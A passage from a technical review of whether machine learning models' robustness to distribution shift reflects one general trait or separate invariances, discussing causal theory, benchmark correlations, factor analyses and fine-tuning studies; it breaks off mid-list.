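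The linear example suggests how a penalty can backfire. S1 is an effect of Y, so the matching condition requires predictions to be uncorrelated with S1 among cases with the same Y. This forces the weight on S1 to zero, which gives the same model as retraining without S1. The mismatched condition requires predictions to be uncorrelated with S1 overall. A predictor that uses only X violates it, because X and S1 are both related to Y. The best linear predictor that satisfies it is 0.4X − 0.21S1 + 0.1S2, with an error of 0.91. It still uses S1, but with the opposite sign, to cancel the correlation between X and S1.

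Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the match is right and some further conditions hold, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training distribution is also the best one on a shifted distribution, provided that only the non-causal link between Y and Z changes and the label frequencies stay the same. In their helpfulness task, ordinarily trained models fell below chance accuracy once the link between sentiment and helpfulness had reversed far enough. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy under the shift but were somewhat less accurate in-distribution. The guarantee covers only Z, as the separate-invariances view would predict.

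Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful as a result. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even if that detail would improve its predictions everywhere. A model that acquired many invariances one at a time could therefore have little left to predict from, unless its stable features were predictive.

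### No single constraint suits every shift

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends this analysis to several attributes at once. Many robustness methods train the model's internal representation to be independent of an attribute, either overall or among examples with the same label. These methods aim to make the representation behave like the stable features, so an independence constraint is valid only if the stable features satisfy it.

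The tool for checking this is d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two variables can be related only if some path between them is open. A variable in the middle of a causal chain leaves the path open, but looking only at cases where that variable has a fixed value closes it. A common effect keeps the path between its causes closed, and fixing its value opens it. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated in general, but if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler has probably been on.

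Applied to the possible relations between an attribute and a label, the rule gives these results:

| Relation | Example of the attribute | Stable features independent of it overall? | Independent of it among examples with the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: no link to the label | Hospital that prepared a tissue slide | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: the label affects the attribute | Background in Waterbirds | No | Yes |
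| Confounded: they share a common cause | Region in satellite images, when some land uses are over-represented in some regions | Yes | No |
| Selected: both affect which examples enter the data | Film genre, when the data include only films with at least 100 reviews | No | Yes |

In Waterbirds, the causal path runs from the stable features to the bird's label and then to the background, which the designers chose based on the label. The features and the background are therefore related until the label is fixed. In the confounded case, the stable features and the common cause both point to the label, so fixing the label creates a relation between them that was not there before. Neither kind of independence constraint, with or without the label fixed, is valid in all four rows. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint on the stable features, the attributes and the label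 is valid for every kind of shift. For any method that always imposes the same constraint, there is a dataset on which its predictor cannot keep the same error across the possible distributions. The researchers offer this as an explanation for why the best method varies with the shift, as Wiles and colleagues, among others, have found.

Their method, CACM, uses a description of how each attribute relates to the label to choose the constraint. They tested it on two-class versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version, colour agreed with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments but in only 10% at test time. In another, the digits were rotated by 15 and 60 degrees in training and by 90 degrees in testing. A final version combined the two shifts. They deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so the best achievable accuracy was 75%.

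| Training method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

IRM, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training environment, beat ordinary training by 19 points on the colour shift but did no better on rotation. Its 50% on colour is no better than guessing, so it may have stopped relying on colour without learning much else. CACM gained almost 40 points on colour and half a point on rotation. When both shifts were applied together, even CACM scored 8 points below its result on rotation alone.

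The colour comparison favours CACM, because only CACM received the colour of each training digit. The researchers also tuned every method on data from the test distribution. On rotation, where all the methods had the same information, the 16 scores lay between 60.6% and 62.5%, so the choice of constraint made little difference.

Kaur and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only the constraint on small NORB, a set of images of toys in which lighting was correlated with the type of toy. The correct constraint gave 85.4% accuracy, and the others gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so knowing the lighting helped even with the wrong constraint.

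The Waterbirds results are more mixed. The theory favours constraints that compare examples with the same label. Switching to this version raised the worst-group accuracy of the MMD method from 68.1% to 77.0%, but lowered that of the DANN method from 78.5% to 69.9%. A valid constraint therefore does not guarantee a better model, and details of the training method can matter as much.

The theorem concerns the constraints a training method imposes. It does not imply that robustness to different shifts is separate in the finished model. In all four rows of the table, the relation between the stable features and the label stays the same. A predictor that used only those features would have the same error under every shift in the class, like "X alone" in the linear example. Such a predictor is hard to find because nobody observes the stable features directly. The training constraints are necessary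 but not sufficient, and they cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

The result supports the separate-invariances view for one family of training methods. It does not rule out a common factor among models, particularly if something other than a constraint, such as broader data, improves their stable features.

### Robustness to every shift requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) give a stronger argument for a general trait in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agents are systems that make decisions to achieve an objective, including classifiers, which choose a label. An agent's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

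The set of shifts is very large. It contains every local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. Examples include setting a variable to a constant, moving an object in an image and adding noise. Unlike the interventions in invariant prediction, these may also act on the label. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

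The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for each correct forecast of rain or dry weather, and it rains on 80% of days. An intervention then prevents rain with probability q, and the agent knows q. The chance of rain becomes 0.8 × (1 − q), so the best forecast switches from rain to dry at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the value of q at which the agent switches can calculate the original chance of rain as 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8. Richens and Everitt repeat this for one variable after another, moving upstream from the objective, until they have the causal diagram and all its probabilities.

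If an agent is optimal under every shift, the recovered model is exact in almost all environments. If the agent has a small regret, the error in each probability is at most proportional to that regret, and the diagram may miss weak causal links. Conversely, another theorem shows that an approximate causal model with small errors is enough to find a policy with small regret under any of these shifts. When regret and model errors are small, the accuracy of one causal model therefore limits how badly an agent can do under all of the shifts, which is close to what the common-factor view claims.

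But low regret is a more demanding standard than a stable error. In the linear example, the predictor that uses only X has an error of 0.5 whatever happens to S1 and S2. An agent that knew which links were intact could reduce the error to 0.2 when both were intact, and to 0.4 when only the link to S2 was. To do so, it would need to know how both attributes depend on Y, whereas the first predictor can ignore them. A classifier could therefore have a stable error under many shifts without learning the full causal model that the theorem describes.

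The agent in the theorem also knows which shift has occurred, while an image classifier usually has only the picture. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unknown shifts is at least as hard, so any knowledge an agent needs when it is told the shift is also needed when it isn't. This is correct for an agent that does achieve low regret without being told. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* still describes the set-up as unnatural, because real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world.

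That post also objects that the theorem is about behaviour, not internal structure. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this does not show that the agent contains such a model as a distinct part and consults it. This matters for the common-factor view, which concerns an underlying property that drives many results. A large collection of separately learned responses could produce the same choices, and the same reconstructed model, without any such property.

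### Partial robustness

Real classifiers are far from achieving low regret under every shift, so the theorem's value depends on what it implies for partly robust models. In the rain example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch its forecast anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the observer's estimate of the chance of rain would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. If a regret of up to 0.6 were allowed, the agent could always forecast dry weather, and the observer could learn nothing from its choices about how often it rains. Error is proportional to regret only while the regret is small.

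A model can also be partly robust by coping with only some shifts. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full causal model. The theorem doesn't imply that this knowledge helps with the remaining shifts. For example, the linear model retrained without S1 is unaffected by changes to S1 but does worse than the original model when S2 breaks. The theorem therefore supports a general trait near the limit of full robustness, but not at the intermediate levels where the classifiers in most benchmark studies lie.

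Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. The extended theorem still assumes that the agents can adapt to the shifts.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtain a result that covers much less competent agents, though it concerns a variety of goals in one fixed environment and not distribution shift. Their agents pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From the agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

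√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that handles sequences of 101 sub-goals and succeeds half as often as the best agent, the error bound is 0.10 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned about that transition. An agent must learn a broad model of its environment to be competent at long tasks, but that model can omit rare transitions. Transition probabilities can't be inferred from the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An image classifier makes one decision per picture, so the result gives little reason to expect that its accuracy depends on a general model of the world.

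*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to addressing intermediate robustness. It replaces low regret on every task with low average regret over a specified mix of tests. Each test is a bet on what will happen after a series of actions. If two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must lose one. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can confuse such histories, but the limit depends on how common the relevant tests are in the mix.

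Nayebi's bound limits how often an agent can confuse histories that a family of tests distinguishes. Suppose the average regret is 5%, and a confident bet means one with at least a 75% chance of winning. If the family makes up half of the mix, the agent can confuse these histories in at most 30% of cases. If the family makes up 5% of the mix, the bound is 300%, so it sets no limit. An agent could therefore do well on average without learning anything this family requires.

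This fits the separate-invariances view, or the intermediate position with a few families of shifts, better than the general-trait view. But Nayebi's theorem requires only that the agent keep the information each family needs. One internal variable could supply that information for several families, and improving it would then help with all of them. Whether trained models share information across families in this way is an empirical question.

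Some recent evidence suggests that causal knowledge does not help equally with all shifts. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that receive the full, correct causal diagram with models that do not. Their out-of-distribution errors matched when both trained on the same data and could observe the whole environment. The diagram did help when the models could observe only part of the environment. Its benefit also varied with the shift. It made no difference when the agents' policy changed and helped most when the joint state of the environment changed.

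## Factor analyses of robustness scores across trained models

The most consistent finding about distribution shift is that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. This correlation is often so strong that little variation is left for a separate robustness trait to explain, and factor analyses of robustness must be based on that remaining variation.

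### Shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

In 2020, Taori and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of 204 models against their accuracy on each shifted test, using axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For each test, they fitted a line to only the 78 standard models, which had been trained on ImageNet without any robustness method. The share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line accounted for (r²) was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for another set of frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

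Some models trained on far more data were above the line, but only slightly on ImageNet-V2. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points there, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. On ImageNet-R, effective robustness reached 29.1 points. ImageNet-A departs from the linear pattern in a different way because of how its creators selected the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

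Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and evaluated each on ordinary and shifted data. Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
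| CIFAR-10 | New collection made in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
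| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the training time, the number of training images or a model's settings moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line but not off it. Pretraining sometimes did the same, but on the wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

On other shifts, the models' scores did not follow a clear line. In Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

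A small mathematical model led them to try that change. Two classes have means μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and the noise by γ, and moves the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. Accuracy becomes

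Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ))

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

which is a straight line on the rescaled axes. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier at 80% falls to about 72%, and one at 95% falls to about 88%.

Scores on any two such shifts would correlate almost perfectly, even though the only relevant difference between the classifiers is ordinary accuracy. The linear pattern is therefore not evidence for a robustness trait. Miller and colleagues add that pretraining data can contain information about Δ, which could help a classifier align with Δ and score above the line. But a second random direction would be nearly perpendicular to Δ, so the same alignment would not help with that shift. Gains above the line are separate in this model because its shifts are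 unrelated by construction. Real shifts can be related. For example, blur and line drawings both remove fine texture.

Newer results confirm that ordinary and shifted accuracy correlate, but the strength of the correlation depends on the shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on disturbances whose strength varies continuously and still finds the correlation. Larger models did better under shift, but within one family of transformers the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36, so their advantage came from higher ordinary accuracy. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) covers models that learn from unlabelled images. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but at only about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A. A correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and either one further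 trait or several could explain it.

### One remaining dimension in 39 models

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimated how many dimensions of variation in robustness scores remain after removing ImageNet accuracy. They used 39 classifiers from 12 groups, including networks trained only on ImageNet, networks first trained on unlabelled images, and the BigTransfer family, some of which were pretrained on much larger collections.

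For each robustness metric, the study fitted a linear regression that predicted the 39 scores from ImageNet accuracy alone. It then ran a principal component analysis on the residuals, the part of each score that the regression did not predict. In a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles, only the first component accounted for significantly more variance than in the shuffled data. The study concluded that the metrics span approximately one significant dimension beyond ImageNet accuracy.

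The common-factor view predicts this kind of result. But the analysis reports how much variance each component accounts for, not which metrics load on it or with what sign, so one significant component could be a general trait or a trade-off. Suppose the residuals of four metrics all correlate at 0.5. The first component then accounts for 62.5% of the variance. It accounts for the same share if two of the metrics measure corruptions and two measure drawings, with correlations of 0.5 within each pair and −0.5 between pairs, even though models that do well on corruptions now tend to do badly on drawings.

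This kind of trade-off is realistic. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared supervised classifiers with CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions. The supervised models did better on most of the robustness tests, but CLIP did better on ImageNet-R and sketches. In a sample containing both types, this difference could produce a leading component on which some tests load positively and others negatively.

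Djolonga's sample predates CLIP, but many of its models are closely related. Thirteen of the 39 belong to the BigTransfer family and share an architecture type and a fine-tuning recipe. The shuffling treats all 39 models as independent, so it breaks up the families. Any difference between families that affects several metrics can therefore make the first component look significant.

Image resolution may be one such difference. Djolonga and colleagues found that adapting models to a higher test resolution often raised accuracy substantially on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but only marginally on ImageNet. The BigTransfer recipe already included this adaptation. A model family could thus score above the regression line on both benchmarks because of how its developers prepared the images. The two scores would then share a cause other than a general ability to cope with shift.

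The sample is also small. With 39 independent models, the correlation between two metrics' residuals must be about 0.32 or more to differ significantly from zero. If the 12 groups are closer to being the independent units, the threshold is about 0.60. Failing to find a significant second component is therefore weak evidence that no second dimension exists.

Many of the metrics share source data. The appendix mentions eight robustness scores in one place and 23 in another. The eight are probably ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, the average over ImageNet-C and two scores for each of two video datasets. Adding ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions separately would give 23. It is unclear which list was used in the component analysis. If it was the longer one, 16 of the 23 metrics came from altered copies of the same photographs, so the component may mostly describe robustness to corruptions. The shorter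 list also contains overlap, because each video dataset has one score that counts correct labels on single frames and another that counts a frame only if the model also labels up to ten frames on either side correctly. The stricter score cannot exceed the looser one, and the two will tend to rise together.

The regression itself may add a shared component. Taori and Miller rescaled their axes because the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is curved on the raw percentage scale, but Djolonga's appendix mentions no such rescaling. If models lay exactly on Miller's theoretical curve with a slope of 0.7, those at 60% and 90% ordinary accuracy would score 57.0% and 81.5% under shift. A straight line through these points predicts 69.3% for a model at 75%, but the curve gives 68.2%. Mid-range models would fall about a point short on every shift with a similar curve, so residuals would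 correlate across shifts even though ordinary accuracy determined every score. The effect would be larger for ImageNet-A, whose curve bends sharply.

Another result suggests that the remaining dimension is narrow. Djolonga and colleagues measured how well each model's average robustness correlated with its performance on 19 new tasks after a little retraining. The correlation was 0.73, but it fell to 0.12 when they first subtracted ImageNet accuracy from robustness. If robustness came from generally richer features, we might expect those features to help with new tasks too. But with only 39 models, the 95% interval around 0.12 is wide, from about −0.20 to 0.42. Retraining could also hide the benefit of richer features, because it lets a model learn features it lacked.

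Among models outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to ImageNet-V2. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and to ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 varies little, so there is little to predict, but comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. If Djolonga's component mainly reflects corruptions, these correlations give little reason to expect it to extend to natural shifts.

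### Four factors in thousands of fine-tuned networks

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger analysis in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned nine pretrained architectures on 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share labels but differ in style, place or source. In the PACS task, for example, a network might train on photographs and then be tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

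The factor analysis used a table with one row per network. Nine architectures, 36 datasets and 24 combinations of training settings give up to 7,776 rows. The columns came from six measures:

- classification error
- log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes
- calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right
- error under adversarial attacks of two different sizes, which count as two measures
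- demographic disparity, which here compares a network's predictions on two groups that an algorithm finds in the data, as a rough measure of invariance

Wenzel and colleagues computed all six measures on ordinary and shifted test data, and the four non-adversarial measures on artificially corrupted data as well, for a total of 16 columns. Four eigenvalues were at least 1, so they retained four factors and rotated them. Other standard rotations gave similar results.

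One factor covered error, log-likelihood and adversarial error on both ordinary and corrupted data. It also loaded strongly on error under natural shift, as the linear relation would suggest. Another factor loaded on almost every metric computed on shifted data and on no other metrics. Calibration error and demographic disparity each had its own factor.

Wenzel and colleagues' analysis could not have shown whether the factor specific to shifted data is one general robustness trait, though it looks like one, because they first averaged each measure over all the shifted datasets in a task. For a network trained on photographs, the scores on paintings, cartoons and sketches became a single number. If scores A and B on two shifts have equal variance and correlate at r, the variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times the variance of either score, so an average over unrelated shifts varies less.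 But the analysis standardises every column to the same variance, so the average looks much the same whether A and B are perfectly correlated or independent.

Two features of the table could produce such a factor even without a robustness trait. The six shifted columns describe the same networks on the same images, so a network that makes many mistakes on those images will tend to score badly on several measures at once. The table also mixes networks trained on different datasets, and some datasets have much harder shifts than others. DeiT, a vision transformer, had an ordinary error of 11.8% on a task of everyday photographs and 12.7% on a task of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, but its errors under shift were 32.8% and 66.1%. The best and worst architectures had average shifted errors of 36.4% and 44.3%, a much smaller gap. A factor found only in shifted metrics may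 therefore reflect the difficulty of each task's shifts more than differences between the networks.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wenzel and colleagues warn that pooling data from several pairs of datasets can suggest a trend that exists in none of them. They therefore calculated a separate correlation for each of 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets and averaged these, giving each task equal weight, but they took no similar precaution in the factor analysis.

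The correlations within pairs are more informative. To adjust for ordinary accuracy, the researchers regressed shifted error on ordinary error within each pair and correlated the residuals with another metric. Error on corrupted images correlated at 0.44 with error under natural shift, only 0.05 below the figure for ordinary error. After adjustment, its correlation was 0.01. (The method removes ordinary error from only one of the two scores, so the result is slightly smaller than a partial correlation, but the difference is negligible here.)

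This is evidence against a trait that spans artificial corruptions and natural shifts, and it agrees with the factor loadings, where the corrupted metrics grouped with the ordinary ones. If Djolonga's remaining dimension consists mainly of corruption scores, it differs from Wenzel's shifted factor. However, the average hides some variation, since corruption metrics predicted shifted accuracy better for networks trained on artificial images, such as clip art, and tested on real photographs than for networks trained on photographs and tested on artificial images.

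Error on other shifted datasets did keep its predictive value. Wenzel and colleagues predicted each network's error on one shifted dataset from its average error on the other shifted datasets in the same task. This average was the best predictor they tested, and it added significant information beyond ordinary error. A network that handles cartoons and paintings unusually well for its ordinary accuracy thus tends to handle sketches well too.

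This is the study's strongest support for shared robustness, though it extends only across shifts within a task. The held-out datasets often change the same property, such as artistic style, camera location or the model of car a picture was taken from. The result is therefore as consistent with a few traits, each covering a family of similar shifts, as with one general trait. Poor training settings may also contribute to the result. Some networks never finished learning, and if ordinary error does not fully reflect how badly they trained, they will do worse than expected on every shifted dataset.

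The plots of ordinary against shifted accuracy also cast doubt on a trait that extends across tasks. Some tasks had clear rising lines like Miller's. In others, networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, all networks failed under shift, or the points formed a cloud. Higher ordinary accuracy never systematically went with lower shifted accuracy. Where ordinary accuracy was nearly perfect and shifted accuracy varied widely, Wenzel and colleagues report that the ranking of networks seemed largely random across pairs of datasets, whereas a general trait should have kept the same networks on top. They judged this from the plots, without a formal test, but it is a more direct observation about separate shifts than their factor analysis provides.

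Robustness measured on ImageNet did not carry over as a distinct trait either. Once the researchers knew a pretrained network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy, its scores on shifted versions of ImageNet added little to their predictions of how it would handle shifts after fine-tuning. However, the study had little chance of detecting such a trait, because it included only nine pretrained networks and their scores on the shifted versions almost perfectly followed their ordinary accuracy.

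### Factor analyses of language models

Language models have much richer tables of scores, and analyses of their capabilities usually find one dominant factor. Zhu found one for recent frontier models. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%. All ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* loaded above 0.76 on a single factor. Other test batteries lead to more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses six for MTEB, which tests the numerical representations that models produce for text.

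None of these analyses measures robustness to distribution shift. A coding test, for example, is not a shifted version of a mathematics test. To calculate effective robustness, researchers would need a score on data like the training data and a matched score on data that differ from it in a known way. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for researchers to do this. The dominant factor in these studies is closer to the overall accuracy that Djolonga and colleagues removed before their analysis.

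*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026) is closer in subject, but it analyses 19 behavioural traits, such as narcissism, agreeableness and honesty, rather than robustness. The researchers started from three base models and used instructions, examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to push copies towards one trait at a time. This gave 73 to 89 altered versions of each base model. Another language model then scored each version's answers for every trait.

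Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a liking for risk
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The factors were very similar in all three base models. Their loadings matched at 0.92 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match and the 95th percentile for random data is 0.58. Hunter and colleagues used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, so the result does not rule out a more general factor behind all the factors.

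These scores measure behavioural traits such as narcissism, not success at a task. A model could keep its accuracy under every shift and have any profile of traits, so three behavioural factors do not imply three kinds of robustness. The study's design is still useful because the researchers created the differences between models themselves. They found that fine-tuning often changed a model in characteristic ways whatever the target trait, and this general drift alone predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.58. They therefore subtracted each method's average side effects for the factor analysis. Without a similar correction, researchers who trained copies of a classifier against different shifts could mistake the general effects of extra training for a common robustness factor.

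As of December 2026, searches of preprints have found no factor analysis of current vision-language or language models that keeps the score for each shift separate. In the closest work on language models, Boglioni and colleagues calculate partial correlations between pairs of shifted test sets instead of extracting factors.

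## Correlations after in-distribution accuracy is removed and test sets are split

If one trait makes models robust, a model that does better on one shifted test than its in-distribution accuracy predicts should tend to do so on others. Factor analyses make this harder to check when they average several shifts before looking for factors. Researchers can check it more directly by keeping each shifted test separate or by splitting one test into parts.

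### Partial correlations during fine-tuning

In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues published partial correlations for seven language models: four sizes of OPT (2022) and three of OLMo2 (2024). They fine-tuned each model on 128, 64 or 32 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from either SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. The dataset they left out became one of seven shifted test sets. Three of the others are adversarial: HANS tests for three simple heuristics, ANLI contains examples people wrote to fool models, and PAWS contains misleading paraphrases. The last three cover science exam questions (SciTail), pronouns (WNLI) and general inference (RTE).

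Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at a series of checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. They calculated partial correlations across the checkpoints, using a smooth curve to remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy.

The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning raises or lowers one general trait, because most pairs of test sets should then have been positively correlated in most models.

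The result is much less informative about differences between models. Suppose varied pretraining data give model P a 10-point advantage over model Q on both HANS and PAWS at every checkpoint, at equal in-distribution accuracy. This constant advantage doesn't affect a correlation calculated within either model's training. That correlation reflects only changes from one checkpoint to the next, which may have other causes, such as a temporary tendency to answer "yes". Boglioni and colleagues chose this design to control for the size and quality of the pretrained models, but it also removes the effect of pretraining data, the main candidate for a common cause.

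Their accuracy figures do allow a small comparison between models. These are the scores of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
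| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OLMo2 and the other model have similar in-distribution accuracy, but OLMo2 leads by 8 to 20 points on the three adversarial sets and trails by 16 points on SciTail. This looks more like robustness to a family of related shifts than one general trait. However, the comparison covers only two models, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether either had seen the test sets in pretraining.

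Scores near chance cause a further problem, because when a model is guessing, most of its residual is noise. Guessing gives 50% on every test set, and all four OPT models stayed within four points of that on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS after training on 128 examples. Suppose real variation accounts for 80% of the residual variance on one test set but only 20% on another. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.24. If the residuals on one set were pure noise, the sign of the correlation would be random. Of the 21 pairs of shifted test sets, 15 include at least one of the three on which OPT was near chance. OLMo2 32B is a better test because it clearly beat chance on most sets, but the OLMo2 models showed no clear pattern either.

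### Curved and reversed accuracy relations

Partial correlations also depend on the shape of the line or curve that researchers use to remove in-distribution accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues repeated their analysis with straight lines and got similar results, but the choice can matter a great deal. A straight line through a curved relation can make residuals rise and fall together, as it may have done in Djolonga's analysis. It can also make them move in opposite directions, as in this invented example, where in-distribution accuracy completely determines both shifted scores:

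| Model | In-distribution | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 52% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 78% |

The best-fitting straight lines leave residuals of +2, −4 and +2 points on test A, and −1, +2 and −1 on test B. The partial correlation is therefore −1, although there is no trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The correlation arises because scores on A rise faster at high accuracy, while scores on B level off.

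Real classifiers can produce such curves. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In their main set-up, about 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the shifted test contained equal numbers of each. In datasets with a spurious attribute, such as Waterbirds, plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy gave a crescent-shaped curve. Rescaling the axes as Miller and colleagues had done straightened the relation only in datasets without a spurious attribute. In a set of 10,000 small images with fixed class sizes, the relation became more curved as Liang and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation.

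On part of some curves, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose. In-distribution accuracy is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, and shifted accuracy is their unweighted average. So if a model gains one point on the majority and loses two on the minority, its in-distribution accuracy rises by 0.7 points while its shifted accuracy falls by 0.5.

The relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. They added random label errors with probability 0.5. Among networks that memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive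 among networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels.

A network has to memorise wrong labels by using irrelevant features, because the features that indicate the correct label cannot account for a wrong one. Suppose an image scores 5 units above the threshold for its correct label, and the network gives each of 60 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1. A shift that moves every one of them by one unit in the harmful direction lowers the score by 6 and changes the predicted label. With 40 such features, the score would fall by only 4 and the prediction would stay correct. In simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy but led the model to use more irrelevant features, so accuracy on shifted data fell.

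Suppose a study pooled networks that had memorised noisy labels with networks that had not. A single line would fit neither group, and the residuals would partly reflect which networks had memorised. Scores on several shifts could then correlate because of memorisation. Memorisation would be a real common cause, but a limited one, because it does harm only when a shift moves the irrelevant features against the network's weights.

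### Reversals inside a single test set

A test set can contain some examples on which better models do better and others on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to find the second kind:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data, and measure each model's in-distribution accuracy.
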